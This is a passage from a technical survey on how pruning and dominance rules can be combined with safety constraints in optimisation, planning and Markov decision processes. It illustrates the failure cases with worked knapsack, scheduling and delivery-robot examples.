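Safety requirements often forbid a combination rather than a single choice. Suppose items 1 and 3 are chemicals that are harmless separately but must not travel together. The loads {1, 4} and {2, 3} now tie for the best profit, 7. The old rules remove both, and the best remaining load is worth 6. Lee and Zhong give the correct rules for knapsacks with such conflicts. Their rules add a precondition. Here, item 4 may not go in without item 3 unless item 1 is already in, and item 2 may not go in without item 1 unless item 3 is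 already in. These rules still remove item 4 alone and item 2 alone, but they keep both best loads. So a designer doesn't have to give up a rule just because its replacement is sometimes unsafe.

### A schedule with a safety gap

The same method works for mappings that shift things. Chu and Stuckey use it to derive a well-known rule for project scheduling, in which tasks share limited resources, some tasks have to wait for others, and the project should finish as early as possible. Their mapping moves one task a single time unit earlier. With a tie-breaker that prefers earlier starts, this always counts as an improvement. The constraint condition has three pieces:

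- The task does not already start at time 0.
- No task that has to come before it ends exactly when it starts.
- No task that uses one of the same resources ends exactly when it starts.

The rule forbids every schedule in which some task meets all of these conditions. In the schedules that remain, each task starts at time 0 or when a related task ends. The part about time 0 comes from a limit on the variable, not from a constraint between tasks. Without it, the mapping could move a task to before the project begins.

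Suppose two painting jobs share a room that holds one job at a time, and a new safety requirement adds an hour of ventilation between them. The old rule makes the later job start exactly when the earlier one ends, which the new requirement forbids. With only these two jobs and time measured in hours, the solver finds no schedule. To account for ventilation, we add to the constraint condition that the later job doesn't start exactly one hour after the earlier one ends. This makes that start time available, and the solver finds the schedule.

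### Replacing an action

In a deterministic problem, a plan is a sequence of actions, and the method can treat it as an assignment. The mapping replaces one action a, taken in state s, with another action a′, and replaces the rest of the plan with a continuation that suits a′. The constraint condition then covers the safety of the whole new plan, and the objective condition covers its return. This leads to a rule for actions:

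*A speed filter may remove a in favour of a′ if every safe continuation after a has a match after a′ that is also safe and gives at least as high a return, counted from s.*

For the delivery robot, no safe continuation after *corridor* matches the ramp's return of 6, so the filter must keep *ramp*. The ramp's return does match that of every safe continuation after *corridor*, so the filter may remove *corridor*. At s1, *push* cannot replace *back out*, because no safe plan contains *push*. A speed filter built on this rule would therefore send the robot up the ramp, and the shield would not need to correct it.

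Ties can make the filter remove an action the robot needs. Suppose the robot can also wait at s0 without penalty, with γ equal to 1. After waiting, it is back at s0 and can still take the ramp, so *wait* can match the return of every continuation after *ramp*. A filter that removes *ramp* for this reason leaves the robot waiting forever. The replacement for "ramp, drive" is "wait, ramp, drive", whose own replacement is "wait, wait, ramp, drive", and so on without end. Requiring a strictly higher return prevents this, as does breaking ties in favor of shorter plans.

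When the safety requirement is a set of forbidden states, matching every safe continuation only requires matching the best one. The condition is then equivalent to Q(s, a) ≤ Q(s, a′), with both values computed over safe policies. An engineer who already had those values would have little need to prune actions for speed. The method is useful when a structural argument can establish the inequality without computing the values, just as comparing two items' weights and profits avoids a search through all the loads.

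### Dominance between planning states

Classical planning has the most developed way of finding such arguments for sequences of actions. A planning task has a known starting state, deterministic actions with costs, and a set of goal states. The planner searches for the lowest-cost plan, where a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A state t dominates a state s if the lowest-cost plan from t costs no more than the lowest-cost plan from s.

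Torralba and Hoffmann, in *Simulation-Based Admissible Dominance Pruning*, prove dominance without computing those plans. They look for a cost-simulation, a relation that counts state t as at least as good as state s only if two conditions hold. If s is a goal, t must be one too. For every move from s to a state s′, there must be a move from t that costs no more and leads to a state t′ at least as good as s′. Doing nothing also counts as a move, at zero cost. During the search, the planner discards a newly reached state if it has already reached a dominating state at the same or lower cost.

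Torralba and Hoffmann give the example of a truck that has to deliver packages. With everything else equal, a state is best if a package is at its destination, next best if it is in the truck, and worst if it is anywhere else. The planner can therefore discard every plan that unloads a package at an irrelevant stop. To avoid the waiting problem, they also require that, when costs tie, the dominating state needs no more zero-cost actions than the state it dominates.

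Their tasks have no separate safety requirement, but a small change to the truck example shows where one would matter. The truck starts at A carrying a hazardous package. It must fetch a permit from C before it can deliver the package to B, and the only road to C runs through a tunnel that the package must not enter. The safe plan is to unload the package at A, fetch the permit, reload and deliver. A dominance relation computed without the tunnel restriction ranks "package in the truck" above "package at A". Because the package starts in the truck, the planner discards the state that results from unloading it, which eliminates every safe plan.

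The engineer fixes this by deleting every move that takes the package into the tunnel before computing the relation. The truck can still drive to C when the package is at A, but it has no matching move when the package is on board. The cost-simulation therefore fails for this pair of states, and the planner keeps the unloaded state. This applies the constraint condition one move at a time.

The cost-simulation can take a long time to compute because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of trucks and packages. Torralba and Hoffmann therefore work on small parts of the task, such as the truck's position or the position of one package. They start by assuming that nearly every state dominates every other, then delete pairs that fail the test until all remaining pairs pass, which takes polynomial time in the size of the parts. One move may replace another in one part only if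 it is at least as good in all the other parts. A safety requirement that links several parts, as the tunnel rule links truck and package, must therefore appear in each part it affects.

On 1,271 tasks from planning competitions, a search without guidance solved 605, and dominance pruning raised this to 662. When a strong heuristic guided the search, pruning raised the number from 833 to 853. In both cases, a switch turned pruning off if it had removed nothing after 1,000 steps. Without the switch, the gains shrank to 19 and 3 tasks, because checking for dominance takes time even when it finds nothing.

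These planners remove states, which affects the agent's list of actions indirectly. Torralba's *From Qualitative to Quantitative Dominance Pruning for Optimal Planning* gives a condition for removing actions directly. It uses a lower bound on how much closer one state is to the goal than another. If an action has cost c and leads to a state that is provably at least c closer to the goal, then that action begins an optimal plan, if any plan exists, and the planner can drop every other action in the current state. Unloading a package at its destination usually qualifies, since it takes one step and brings the goal one step closer.

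A pruning rule that keeps only one action is an extreme case of the guarantee that at least one optimal action remains, so it is only as reliable as the safety information in the model it uses.

When t does not fully dominate s, it is useful to know which plans from s it can still match. In *What Makes You Special?*, Tollund, Larsen and Torralba compute a finite automaton that describes these plans. A finite automaton is a simple machine that accepts some sequences of actions and rejects others. In their example, two states differ only in fuel, 70 units against 50, and each drive uses one unit. The state with less fuel matches every plan with at most 50 drives. They use this information to improve the planner's cost estimates, but it added little to estimates that were already good. It could also help someone design a filter, because pruning s would put the unmatched plans at risk. In the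 tunnel example, these would include the plan that fetches the permit while the package waits at A.

### How far a program can find the rules

In Chu and Stuckey's method, a person chooses the mappings and works out the conditions. Lee and Zhong automate both for a class of problems. Their program looks for pairs of partial assignments, each giving values to the same few variables, such that one can always replace the other. It imposes these requirements on a pair:

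- The two partial assignments differ.
- With all other variables unchanged, the replacement never makes the objective worse.
- With all other variables unchanged, the replacement never breaks a constraint that the original satisfied.
- If the two tie, a fixed order decides which one stays.

These requirements form a small, separate constraint problem, and an ordinary solver can list all its solutions. Each solution yields a nogood, a constraint that forbids one combination of values. For items 1 and 2 of the knapsack, the program finds that "item 1 in, item 2 out" can replace "item 1 out, item 2 in". Forbidding the second combination is the same as requiring x₁ ≥ x₂.

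The program handles the ban correctly if the ban is in the model before generation starts. A replacement may only use values that its variables are allowed to take, so once x₃ must be 0, the program cannot generate a replacement that includes item 3. Nogoods generated before the ban may rely on such replacements, so the designer has to generate them again.

Lee and Zhong tested the program on six types of problem, with a limit of two hours per instance. For one set of set-covering problems, nogoods on up to three variables cut the average time from 5,676 seconds to 4.7 seconds (including the time to generate the nogoods), a speed-up of about 1,213 times. With a fixed search order, the largest speed-up was about 306 times, measured against runs that hit the time limit. The program was also up to about 211 times faster than hand-written dominance rules.

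But these figures compare one constraint solver with and without the nogoods. An integer programming solver handled the same set-covering problems in about a hundredth of a second, and it was also faster on most of the other linear problems. The case for generated rules is stronger on problems that are poorly suited to integer programming. In a meeting-scheduling problem with a nonlinear objective, the integer programming solver timed out on every instance, while the nogoods cut the constraint solver's time by 44% to 82%.

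Generation is also slow. For knapsacks with 300 items, it took about 22 minutes, after which the solver needed less than three seconds. Generating nogoods on up to four variables took the full hour allowed for knapsacks with 150 items or more. An agent whose safety requirement changes between actions could not regenerate its rules this way, so it would need rules with a safety precondition that it can check immediately.

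Rules that preserve the optimum can still delay the first usable answer. Chu and Stuckey warn that a solver with a poor search order may meet many mediocre solutions before a good one. Dominance rules remove the mediocre ones, so the solver may reach its time limit with no solution, even though an unpruned search would have found one. For an agent with a deadline, a mediocre safe plan is much better than none. One remedy, which they call dominance jumping, is to move the search to the dominating option whenever a rule removes the option it dominates.

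How the designer writes the safety requirement affects how much pruning remains. For the two chemicals, Lee and Zhong's program finds the rules with preconditions if the designer writes the conflict as "item 1 is out or item 3 is out". If the designer writes it as x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1, which allows exactly the same loads, the program applies a stricter test and finds no such rules. Both versions are safe, but the inequality loses speed unnecessarily.

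The program originally accepted only certain forms of objective and constraint, such as weighted sums and counting constraints. Lee and Zhong (2023), in *Exploiting Functional Constraints in Automatic Dominance Breaking for Constraint Optimization*, extended it to nested formulas. The new version breaks a formula into simple functions and checks whether each one rises or falls with its inputs. One of their examples requires 2z₁ − 3z₂z₃ ≤ 5, with all three variables positive. Lowering z₁ or raising z₂ can never break this constraint, and the program can detect this automatically. Many physical safety limits behave similarly, since more distance or less speed rarely makes a vehicle less safe. A safety filter that exists only as a neural network or a simulator provides no formula to break down, so someone would first have to write a constraint at least as strict as the filter.

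When the program was too slow at full size, Lee and Zhong ran it on small instances and looked for patterns in the nogoods it generated. They found compact general rules this way for a steel-production problem and a course-planning problem. A designer could look for safe pruning rules in the same way, but would still have to use the four steps to prove that a pattern seen in small instances holds at full size.

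## Running several pruning rules at once

The four-step method gives each pruning rule its own proof, but solvers and planners usually run many rules at once. Rules that are each valid alone can together remove every optimal solution, or even every solution.

### Replacement loops

Lee and Zhong show the problem with two identical items. In the knapsack with a capacity of 5, item 3 (profit 6, weight 3) and item 4 (profit 4, weight 4) stay the same, but items 1 and 2 now each have a profit of 2 and a weight of 2. Either of these identical items can always replace the other, so the rules x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁ are each valid.

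The best loads contain item 3 and one of the two identical items, and are worth 8. Either rule alone keeps one of these loads, but together the rules allow only loads with both identical items or neither. Item 3 plus both identical items would weigh 7, which is too heavy, so the best remaining load is item 3 alone, worth 6. An even smaller example has one variable, which can be 0 or 1, and a constant objective. Each value can replace the other, so a solver that applies both replacements removes both values and reports that the problem has no solution.

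Each rule's dominance relation has no loops, as Theorem 1 requires. The loop appears only when a solver uses both relations, because each load is then the other's replacement.

Loops can also involve more than two rules. Chu and Stuckey describe one in a patience game where the player moves cards one at a time from 17 piles to a central stack. Two threes of different suits can often swap places in the sequence of moves, so a rule may fix their order. For one layout, three such rules are each valid alone. When the relevant swap is possible, the first puts the three of spades before the three of hearts, the second puts hearts before diamonds, and the third puts diamonds before spades. If all three swaps are possible, no order satisfies all three rules. Any two are compatible (for example, spades, hearts, diamonds satisfies the first two), so testing the rules in pairs would miss the conflict.

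### One ranking for all the rules

The simplest remedy is to require every replacement to be strictly better. By Chu and Stuckey's Theorem 2, a solver can then add any number of rules from the four-step method at once to a finite problem, as long as they all lower the same cost f. The optimal value doesn't change, and a solvable problem stays solvable.

The proof uses the same chain of replacements as Theorem 1. The cost falls at every step, whichever rule supplied the replacement, so the chain cannot loop and ends at a solution that every rule keeps. A designer with 50 rules therefore needs 50 proofs and doesn't have to check combinations of rules.

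Even if each pruning rule requires a strict improvement, several rules together can remove every option if they minimize different quantities. Suppose a vehicle can take only a motorway or a back road. One filter removes the motorway because the back road uses less energy, and another removes the back road because the motorway is faster, so the vehicle has no route left. The rules must minimize the same quantity and use the same constraints, including the safety requirement.

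Strict rules don't prune between tied solutions, so they miss some possible pruning. Chu and Stuckey's Theorem 3 allows ties to be broken by replacing f with a finer ranking f′, which must keep every strict ordering in f but may also rank solutions that tie under f. Every rule must then lower f′. If f′ ranks item 1 ahead of its identical partner, x₁ ≥ x₂ is still a valid rule but x₂ ≥ x₁ is not, so the load worth 8 survives.

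Lee and Zhong's program uses lexicographic order, which compares two assignments by the first variable on which they differ and prefers the smaller value. Every rule keeps the optimal solution that comes first in this order, because a rule could remove it only by supplying an equally good solution that comes even earlier, and none exists. The earlier limit of a single one-optimal filter per stack therefore no longer applies, since the filters conflicted only when each could keep a different optimal solution.

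Using lexicographic order alone can exclude useful rules. In the original knapsack, item 1 was lighter and more profitable than item 2. But taking item 1 and leaving item 2 is (1, 0), which comes after (0, 1), so the program would not have generated the rule x₁ ≥ x₂. Lee and Zhong therefore compare profit first, then quantities such as total weight, and finally the individual variables.

When different teams write an agent's filters, the filters may break ties differently. If one goes by action number and the other keeps the gentler movement, together they can delete both of two equally good actions. Agreeing on a shared tie-breaker takes little effort, but the teams need to document it.

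### Deriving each rule from what the others left

Rules that cannot share a ranking can still work together if the designer adds them one at a time. The first rule becomes a constraint of the problem. The designer then derives the second rule for this reduced problem, so its replacements must also satisfy the first rule. Each step preserves the optimal value, so the whole sequence does too.

Suppose x₁ ≥ x₂ is already in place for the identical items. The second rule would exchange item 1 for item 2, but the resulting load would violate x₁ ≥ x₂. The constraint condition therefore fails, and the second rule is dropped. The designer treats the first rule just like a safety constraint added late.

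The drawback is that the second proof may depend on the first rule. If somebody later changes or switches off the first rule, the designer has to recheck every rule derived after it. The order also matters, because an early rule that removes little can block a later one that would have removed a lot.

A program can easily break this scheme by accident if it computes all its masks in parallel from the full action list and then combines them, because each filter can then rely on actions that another deletes. Running the filters in sequence helps only if each one works from the list the previous one left, in later states as well as the current one. In the corridor example, before the speed filter deletes *ramp*, it would have to check that *corridor* is still available and that the robot can still do something safe at the end of the corridor.

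### Symmetries and the order of actions

Many solvers and planners exploit symmetry. If two trucks are identical, swapping their jobs gives an equally good plan, so the software needs to search only one of the two. Symmetry rules break ties, so they can run into the same loops. *A Unified Framework for Symmetry Handling* (van Doornmalen and Hojny, 2022) presents a way to apply different symmetry methods simultaneously in integer programming. On a broad set of instances, the framework outperformed the symmetry methods in the solver SCIP. It combines symmetry methods only with one another, so a symmetry rule and a strong dual reduction can still break the same tie in opposite directions, as the two reductions in Wang and colleagues' example did.

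Planners have a similar problem with rules about sequences of actions. Move pruning forbids a sequence if another sequence always gives the same result at no higher cost. Duplicate detection discards a path to a state that the planner has already reached at the same or lower cost. Each rule is valid alone, but using both can remove every lowest-cost plan.

Suppose a robot with its lamp on has to dock at a charging bay, and docking always turns the lamp off. It can reach the bay by "drive", which leaves the lamp as it is, or by "drive and light", which switches the lamp on. Both actions have the same cost. Move pruning forbids docking straight after "drive and light", because "drive, dock" always gives the same result. If the planner tries "drive and light" first, it reaches the bay with the lamp on. It then tries "drive", reaches the same state, and discards this path as a duplicate. Now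 it cannot dock, because the only path it kept ends in "drive and light". Each rule removed one path because the other could replace it, as with the identical items. The planner could still have docked if both rules had favoured "drive".

Other combinations have been proved safe. Partial-order reduction lets a planner skip one ordering of actions that give the same result in either order. One form of it, strong stubborn sets, keeps only a subset of the actions in each state, chosen so that an optimal plan can still begin with one of them. In *Integrating Partial Order Reduction and Symmetry Elimination for Cost-Optimal Classical Planning*, Wehrle, Helmert and colleagues show that existing symmetry-based search algorithms can safely use strong stubborn sets. They also derive a tighter integration of the two techniques. In model checking, where software searches a system's possible states for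 errors, *Combining partial order and symmetry reductions* (1997) had already provided an abstract framework and algorithms for using both.

A safety requirement can invalidate either technique if it is added after the software has looked for symmetries and interchangeable orders. Two otherwise identical trucks are no longer interchangeable if only one may enter a tunnel. Similarly, if a 100-litre tank contains 97 litres, a model that ignores its capacity will show that adding 5 litres and draining 5 litres leaves 97 in either order, but adding first would make the real tank overflow. A planner that has kept only "add, drain" has discarded the safe order. The software should therefore look for symmetries and interchangeable orders in a model that already includes the safety requirement.

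### Infinitely many plans

Ranking solutions the same way in every rule prevents loops, but the chain of replacements also has to end. Chu and Stuckey give the example of minimising x over all the integers. Every integer can be replaced by the next smaller one, which is strictly better. The rules therefore remove every integer without forming a loop, and the problem appears to have no solutions even though it has infinitely many.

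This problem has no optimum. In problems that have one, strict rules cannot remove it, because nothing is strictly better, but tie-breaking rules can. For example, if all integers have the same cost, every integer is optimal, but a tie-breaker that prefers smaller numbers removes them all.

Continuous actions create the same risk. Suppose a vehicle must stay below 30 metres per second, and its reward rises with speed. For any speed below 30, there is a higher one that is also below 30, so a strict speed filter removes every safe speed. If the limit is "at most 30", the filter keeps exactly 30. In general, a best action exists if the reward is continuous and the set of safe actions is bounded and includes its boundary. A tie-breaker also needs a best value among the optimal actions. On a computer, rounding makes the list of speeds finite, so the filter would keep the largest number the machine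 can represent below 30, leaving almost no safety margin.

An agent with only two actions can have infinitely many plans if its horizon is unbounded. For example, suppose a robot may collect a payment once, at any step n, and receives 1 − 1/n with no discounting. Collecting one step later always pays more than collecting now. A filter that removes *collect* for this reason does so at every step, so the robot waits forever and receives nothing.

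A fixed horizon avoids this when the states and actions are finite. Discounting with γ below 1 also avoids it, because some optimal policy then assigns one action to each state, and a finite problem has finitely many such policies. The proof should compare those policies rather than individual plans of unlimited length.

Another option is to require a minimum improvement. If each replacement must be better by at least, for example, 0.5, and returns are bounded above, every chain of replacements ends after finitely many steps at a surviving plan no worse than the original. If the vehicle's reward equals its speed, this filter keeps all speeds from 29.5 up to the limit. It prunes less, but it also works when no best action exists.

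### A combined screen with a loss limit

In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) combine two removal rules for sequential decisions and prove that the rules work together. They aim to offer doctors and patients a choice of treatments while limiting how much any sequence of choices can reduce expected health. Because the patient's future is uncertain, they use several models, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities.

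Song and Marrero consider problems with a finite horizon and require a policy's expected return to be within δ of the best possible return for every model, state and decision time. With a single model, the optimal policy always meets this requirement. With several models, the best action in one may be poor in another, so there may be no policy that meets the requirement in all of them. They want to be able to prove that no such policy exists when that is the case, so they remove actions in a way that never eliminates the last acceptable policy.

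For one model and one decision time, let V(s) be the optimal value of the current state, V′(j) the optimal value of state j at the next decision time, and P(j | s, a) the probability that action a leads to j. The one-step loss is what the agent gives up by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards:

ℓ(s, a) = V(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σⱼ P(j | s, a) V′(j)

If a policy takes action a in state s, its total loss from s is ℓ(s, a) plus γ times its expected loss from the next state on. Later losses are never negative, so if ℓ(s, a) > δ in any model, every policy that takes a in s exceeds the limit δ, and the screen removes a.

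The other rule compares a with a possible replacement a′. An acceptable policy need not act optimally later, but its value in each next state j must lie between V′(j) − δ and V′(j). The rule looks for the least favorable values in those ranges. Let Δⱼ = P(j | s, a′) − P(j | s, a). The smallest possible gain from the exchange is

μ(a′, a) = r(s, a′) − r(s, a) + γ Σⱼ Δⱼ Wⱼ

where Wⱼ is V′(j) − δ if Δⱼ > 0, and V′(j) otherwise. States that become more likely get their lowest acceptable value, and the others get their highest. If μ is positive in every model, a′ beats a whatever acceptable policy the agent follows afterwards. The screen may then remove a, provided that it keeps a′ or an action that replaces a′ through further comparisons of this kind.

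The formula has a simpler form. Let D be the sum of the positive Δⱼ, which is the share of probability that the exchange moves to different states. Then

μ(a′, a) = Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) − γδD

So the value of a′ must be higher by more than γδD. The table gives an example with one model, δ = 2 and γ = 1, in which each action leads to a single state.

| Action | Reward | Next state | Optimal value there | Q | One-step loss | Result |
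|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | j1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | kept |
| B | −0.5 | j1 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | removed, since A gains 0.5 |
| C | 0 | j2 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | kept, since A might lose 1.5 |
| D | 0 | j3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | removed, since 3 exceeds the limit |

B and C have the same Q, but only B is pruned. A and B lead to the same state, so what happens next affects them equally. A and C lead to different states, so a policy might act optimally in j2 and collect 9.5 after C, but act badly in j1 and collect only 8 after A. Replacing C with A would then lower the policy's value, which could push an earlier state over the limit.

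Song and Marrero state in Proposition EC.1 that the two rules together preserve the existence of an acceptable policy. The proof starts with any acceptable policy, which cannot use an action that the one-step rule removes. If the policy uses an action a that the comparison rule removes, replacing a with a′ raises the value at that state and time in every model. Later values stay the same, and earlier ones cannot fall because they depend on later values through nonnegative probabilities. The new policy is therefore also acceptable.

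If the screen has also removed a′, we move to its replacement. These replacements cannot form a loop, because each one strictly raises the action's value for any fixed set of later values, so a loop would make an action better than itself. Since there are finitely many actions, the chain ends at one that the screen keeps.

The one-step rule cannot break the chain either, because it never removes an action that an acceptable policy uses. If an acceptable policy uses a, replacing a with a′ gives another acceptable policy, so the rule also keeps a′.

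Repeating the exchange at every state and time gives an acceptable policy that uses only the remaining actions. Removals in different states don't interfere, because each comparison holds for every acceptable continuation and so stays valid even if another removal deletes some of them. The proof also shows that the final policy is at least as good as the original in every model and every state. If a comparison is too close to settle numerically, the program can keep the action.

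With this guarantee, if no policy on the reduced lists meets the limit, none on the full lists does either. Song and Marrero point out that without such a proof, failing to find a policy shows only that the restricted problem has no solution. The delivery robot's report that no safe policy existed came from treating such a failure as proof about the full problem.

A related elimination rule compares δ with the sum of the one-step loss and a lower bound on later losses. In 244 of 384 generated problems with uncertain models, it proved that no policy with one fixed action per state could meet the limit.

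### Adding a separate hazard

Song and Marrero call a policy safe if it meets the loss limit, so "safe" in their proposition means only that the agent doesn't give up too much reward, not that it avoids collisions or any other separate hazard.

The screen would remove the wrong action if it were applied to the delivery robot without the shield. The best return from s0 would then be 10, through *corridor* and *push*, so *ramp* would have a one-step loss of 4. With δ = 3, the screen would delete *ramp*, the first action in the best safe plan. If the shield removes *push* first and the designer recomputes the values, the best return from s0 is 6. The one-step loss is then 0 for *ramp* and 5 for *corridor*, so the screen deletes *corridor* instead.

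This order is enough when safety means avoiding forbidden states. Every policy that picks only from a classical shield's list is safe, so swapping one listed action for another cannot create a hazard. Song and Marrero's medical study has a similar structure. Its action lists exclude drug combinations expected to lower blood pressure too far, and it measures losses against the best policy that uses only those lists.

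A limit on expected total harm needs an additional condition, because actions that are acceptable separately can exceed the limit together. Let c(s, a) be the expected harm from taking a in s, with later harm discounted by γ as well. For each next state j, the designer needs a lower and an upper bound on the harm that an acceptable policy can still cause from there. The screen may exchange a for a′ only if, in every model,

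c(s, a′) − c(s, a) + γ Σⱼ Δⱼ Hⱼ ≤ 0

where Hⱼ is the upper bound if Δⱼ > 0 and the lower bound otherwise. The exchange then raises the return without raising expected harm in this state or any earlier one, and the rest of the proof carries over. Harm may tie, because the strict gain in reward already prevents loops. But if the bounds on later harm are loose, few exchanges will pass, and the screen will remove little.

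## Pruning actions in sequential decisions under a hard safety rule

Song and Marrero's screen needs the optimal value of every state, which an engineer pruning to save computation usually doesn't have yet. An older test needs only an upper and a lower bound on each value. With one change, it also works under a hard safety rule, one that forbids particular states or actions outright.

### Removing an action with two bounds

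MacQueen (1967) described the test in a short letter, *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems*. Let U(s, a) be an upper bound on Q(s, a), and L(s) a lower bound on V(s). If

U(s, a) < L(s)

then Q(s, a) < V(s), so a is suboptimal in s and the planner can drop it permanently. On a standard problem about when to replace a car, the test cut the planner's computation by a conservatively estimated 75%.

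The test works with any valid bounds, as *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014) points out for the version that minimises cost. Planners often get an upper bound by solving an easier problem and a lower bound by evaluating one policy. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes this for agents that cannot observe their state directly. An agent that could see the state would do at least as well, so its value is an upper bound. The value of a "blind" policy, which ignores all observations, is a lower bound.

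### Which bound may ignore safety

Under a safety rule, only the values of safe policies matter. Let V_safe(s) be the highest value any safe policy achieves from a viable state s, and let Q_safe(s, a) be the highest value any safe policy achieves after taking the safe action a in s.

Dropping the safety rule adds policies and removes none, so the optimal value cannot fall. An upper bound computed without the rule is therefore still valid with it.

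A lower bound computed without the rule may not be valid, because the policy behind it may be unsafe and earn more than V_safe(s). L(s) has to come from a policy known to be safe from s, such as a certified backup controller. If the engineer knows of no such policy, L(s) is minus infinity and the test removes nothing in s. This gives a joint test:

*A speed filter may remove a in s if U(s, a) < L(s), where U may ignore the safety rule but L is a lower bound on the value of a policy known to be safe from s.*

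The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and either a fixed horizon or a discount factor below 1. In any viable state s, some safe action a* achieves V_safe(s). Then

U(s, a*) ≥ Q_safe(s, a*) = V_safe(s) ≥ L(s)

so the test keeps a*. A classical shield keeps it too, because it removes only unsafe actions. Every viable state therefore still has a safe action after both filters have run. Whichever surviving action the agent picks, it reaches another viable state, where the same argument applies. The agent never runs out of actions, and it can still achieve the safe optimum.

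The joint test protects the best safe action in every viable state, including states that the best policy never visits. This guarantee is stronger than the all-optimal promise, which protects only the best policies from the starting state. A speed filter that deleted only *back out* met the all-optimal promise but left the corridor without an exit. The joint test therefore keeps *back out*, so an agent that takes a wrong turn can still recover.

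The inequality has to be strict. If both bounds are exact, U(s, a*) equals L(s), and a test with ≤ would remove the best safe action.

Removals of this kind also need little rechecking when the safety rule changes. If U doesn't depend on the rule, no change to the rule can invalidate it. L stays valid as long as the policy behind it remains safe. Loosening the rule keeps that policy safe, so all the removals stand. After tightening the rule, the engineer has to recheck only the policies behind the lower bounds, so it helps to store them with the removals they justified.

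The argument depends on the safety rule being hard. Under a cap on total cost, an action's safety also depends on what the agent does at other times, so keeping the most valuable safe action in each state may not be enough.

### The corridor and the ramp again

Suppose the engineer knows a safe policy under which the delivery robot takes the ramp at s0, drives on at s2, and backs out if it reaches s1. The policy's values are 6 at s0, 1 at s1 and 6 at s2. The table shows what happens when each bound accounts for or ignores safety. The shield removes *push* in every case.

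| Upper bounds | Lower bounds | Speed filter removes | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore safety | Ignore safety | *ramp*, *back out* | No action at s1 |
| Safe actions only | Ignore safety | *corridor*, *ramp*, *back out* | No action at s0 |
| Ignore safety | From the safe policy | nothing | Return of 6 available |
| Safe actions only | From the safe policy | *corridor* | Return of 6 available |

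Lower bounds that ignore safety cause both failures. They include a return of 10 that the robot is not allowed to collect, so every safe action at s0 and s1 looks poor by comparison. More accurate upper bounds make the problem worse, because the filter then deletes *corridor* as well.

Upper bounds that ignore safety are harmless, but they prune less. The filter keeps *corridor* because the upper bound of 10 on that action includes the reward for *push*. If the engineer runs the shield first and computes upper bounds over the remaining actions, the bound on *corridor* falls to 1, and the filter removes the action.

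A safe policy with a low return also limits pruning. If the engineer knew only the policy that enters the corridor and backs out, L(s0) would be 1, and neither action at s0 could be pruned because both have upper bounds of at least 1. Backup controllers tend to have low returns, so an engineer who wants to prune a lot needs a safe policy that also performs well.

Many planners calculate bounds backwards, taking the maximum over the actions in each state. For lower bounds, this maximum must cover safe actions only. Otherwise *push* raises L(s1) to 10, and the error spreads to s0.

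### Approximate values and bounds from data

A planner often has approximate values instead of separate bounds. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, use a simple threshold for this case. Suppose v is within ε of the optimal value in every state. The planner can drop a in s if

r(s, a) + γ Σⱼ P(j | s, a) v(j) − v(s) < −(1 + γ)ε

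The left side estimates the gain from taking a, which is Song and Marrero's one-step loss with the sign reversed. Errors of ε in v(s) and in the values of the next states can change the estimate by at most (1 + γ)ε, so an estimate below the threshold means the true gain is negative. Graur and colleagues alternate between solving the problem approximately and discarding actions. When no more actions can be discarded, their current policy is exactly optimal.

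Under a safety rule, v has to approximate V_safe. With γ = 1, the robot's true gain from *corridor* is 1 − 6 = −5, so the planner is certain to remove it if ε is below 1.25. If v instead approximates the values without safety, *ramp* appears to have a gain of 6 − 10 = −4, and the planner is certain to remove it if ε is below 1. More computation makes this mistake more likely, but deleting the unsafe actions from the model before the first approximate solve prevents it.

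Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) adapted the elimination test to learning. Their agent estimates rewards and transitions from experience, then adds and subtracts a margin to get upper and lower bounds on each action's value. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried the action. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at all times, so the agent never removes an optimal action. The agent stops once the two bounds on every remaining action differ by less than ε(1 − γ)/2, at which point its policy is within ε of the optimum.

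A shield interferes with this scheme by stopping the agent from trying unsafe actions. The robot never tries *push*, so the upper bound on *push* never falls. If the upper bound on s1 includes *push*, the bound on *corridor* stays high too, and the filter can never remove *corridor*. The robot keeps all its safe actions but gains no speed. Leaving known unsafe actions out of both calculations fixes this.

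*Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (Xu, Ma and Du, 2021) has the agent take the remaining action with the widest gap between its bounds. The paper cites a proof that picking at random instead can lead to exponentially large losses. But the action with the widest gap is often one the agent has never tried, such as *push*, so the shield has to remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

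Xu and colleagues call a state decided when only one action remains in it. The agent can then estimate the values of earlier states from the rewards it collects by taking that action. If the bounds ignore safety, *push* could be the only action left in s1, even though the shield will never allow it.

### Computing the safe actions and viable states

The joint test takes the shield's list of safe actions as given. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, give a compact way to compute it for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Each action has an average cost, and the rule forbids any action whose average cost is above a threshold τ. The computation starts at the end of the task:

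1. After the last step, every state counts as viable.
2. At each earlier step, an action is safe if its cost is at most τ and every state it might lead to is viable at the next step.
3. A state is viable if it has at least one safe action.

Let *push* have a cost of 1 and the robot's other actions a cost of 0, with τ = 0.6. *Back out* and *drive* are safe at the second step, so s1 and s2 are viable. Both *corridor* and *ramp* are therefore safe at the first step.

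The third rule is the reason to start from the full list of actions. On the delivery robot's pruned list, the computation wrongly rejected s1 and then s0, because the speed filter had deleted *back out* and *ramp*. A shorter list can make the computation reject safe actions but never approve unsafe ones.

The safety computation has to come before pruning unless there is a proof that the speed filter keeps the best safe action in every viable state. A filter that uses the joint test does keep it, so the computation finds the same viable states on the pruned list of actions as on the full one. An engineer who already has safe backup policies can therefore prune with that filter first and run the safety computation on the smaller problem.

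In an experiment by Zuo and colleagues, an agent faced a five-step task in which one branch returned 1 and the other 0.4. The better branch led to a state where both available actions had a cost of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.6. Once the agent had enough data to rule out both actions, the backward computation excluded the whole branch, and the agent never entered it again in any of 20 runs. A variant that judged each action only by its own cost went back to that branch about 9,910 times on average in 10,000 episodes.

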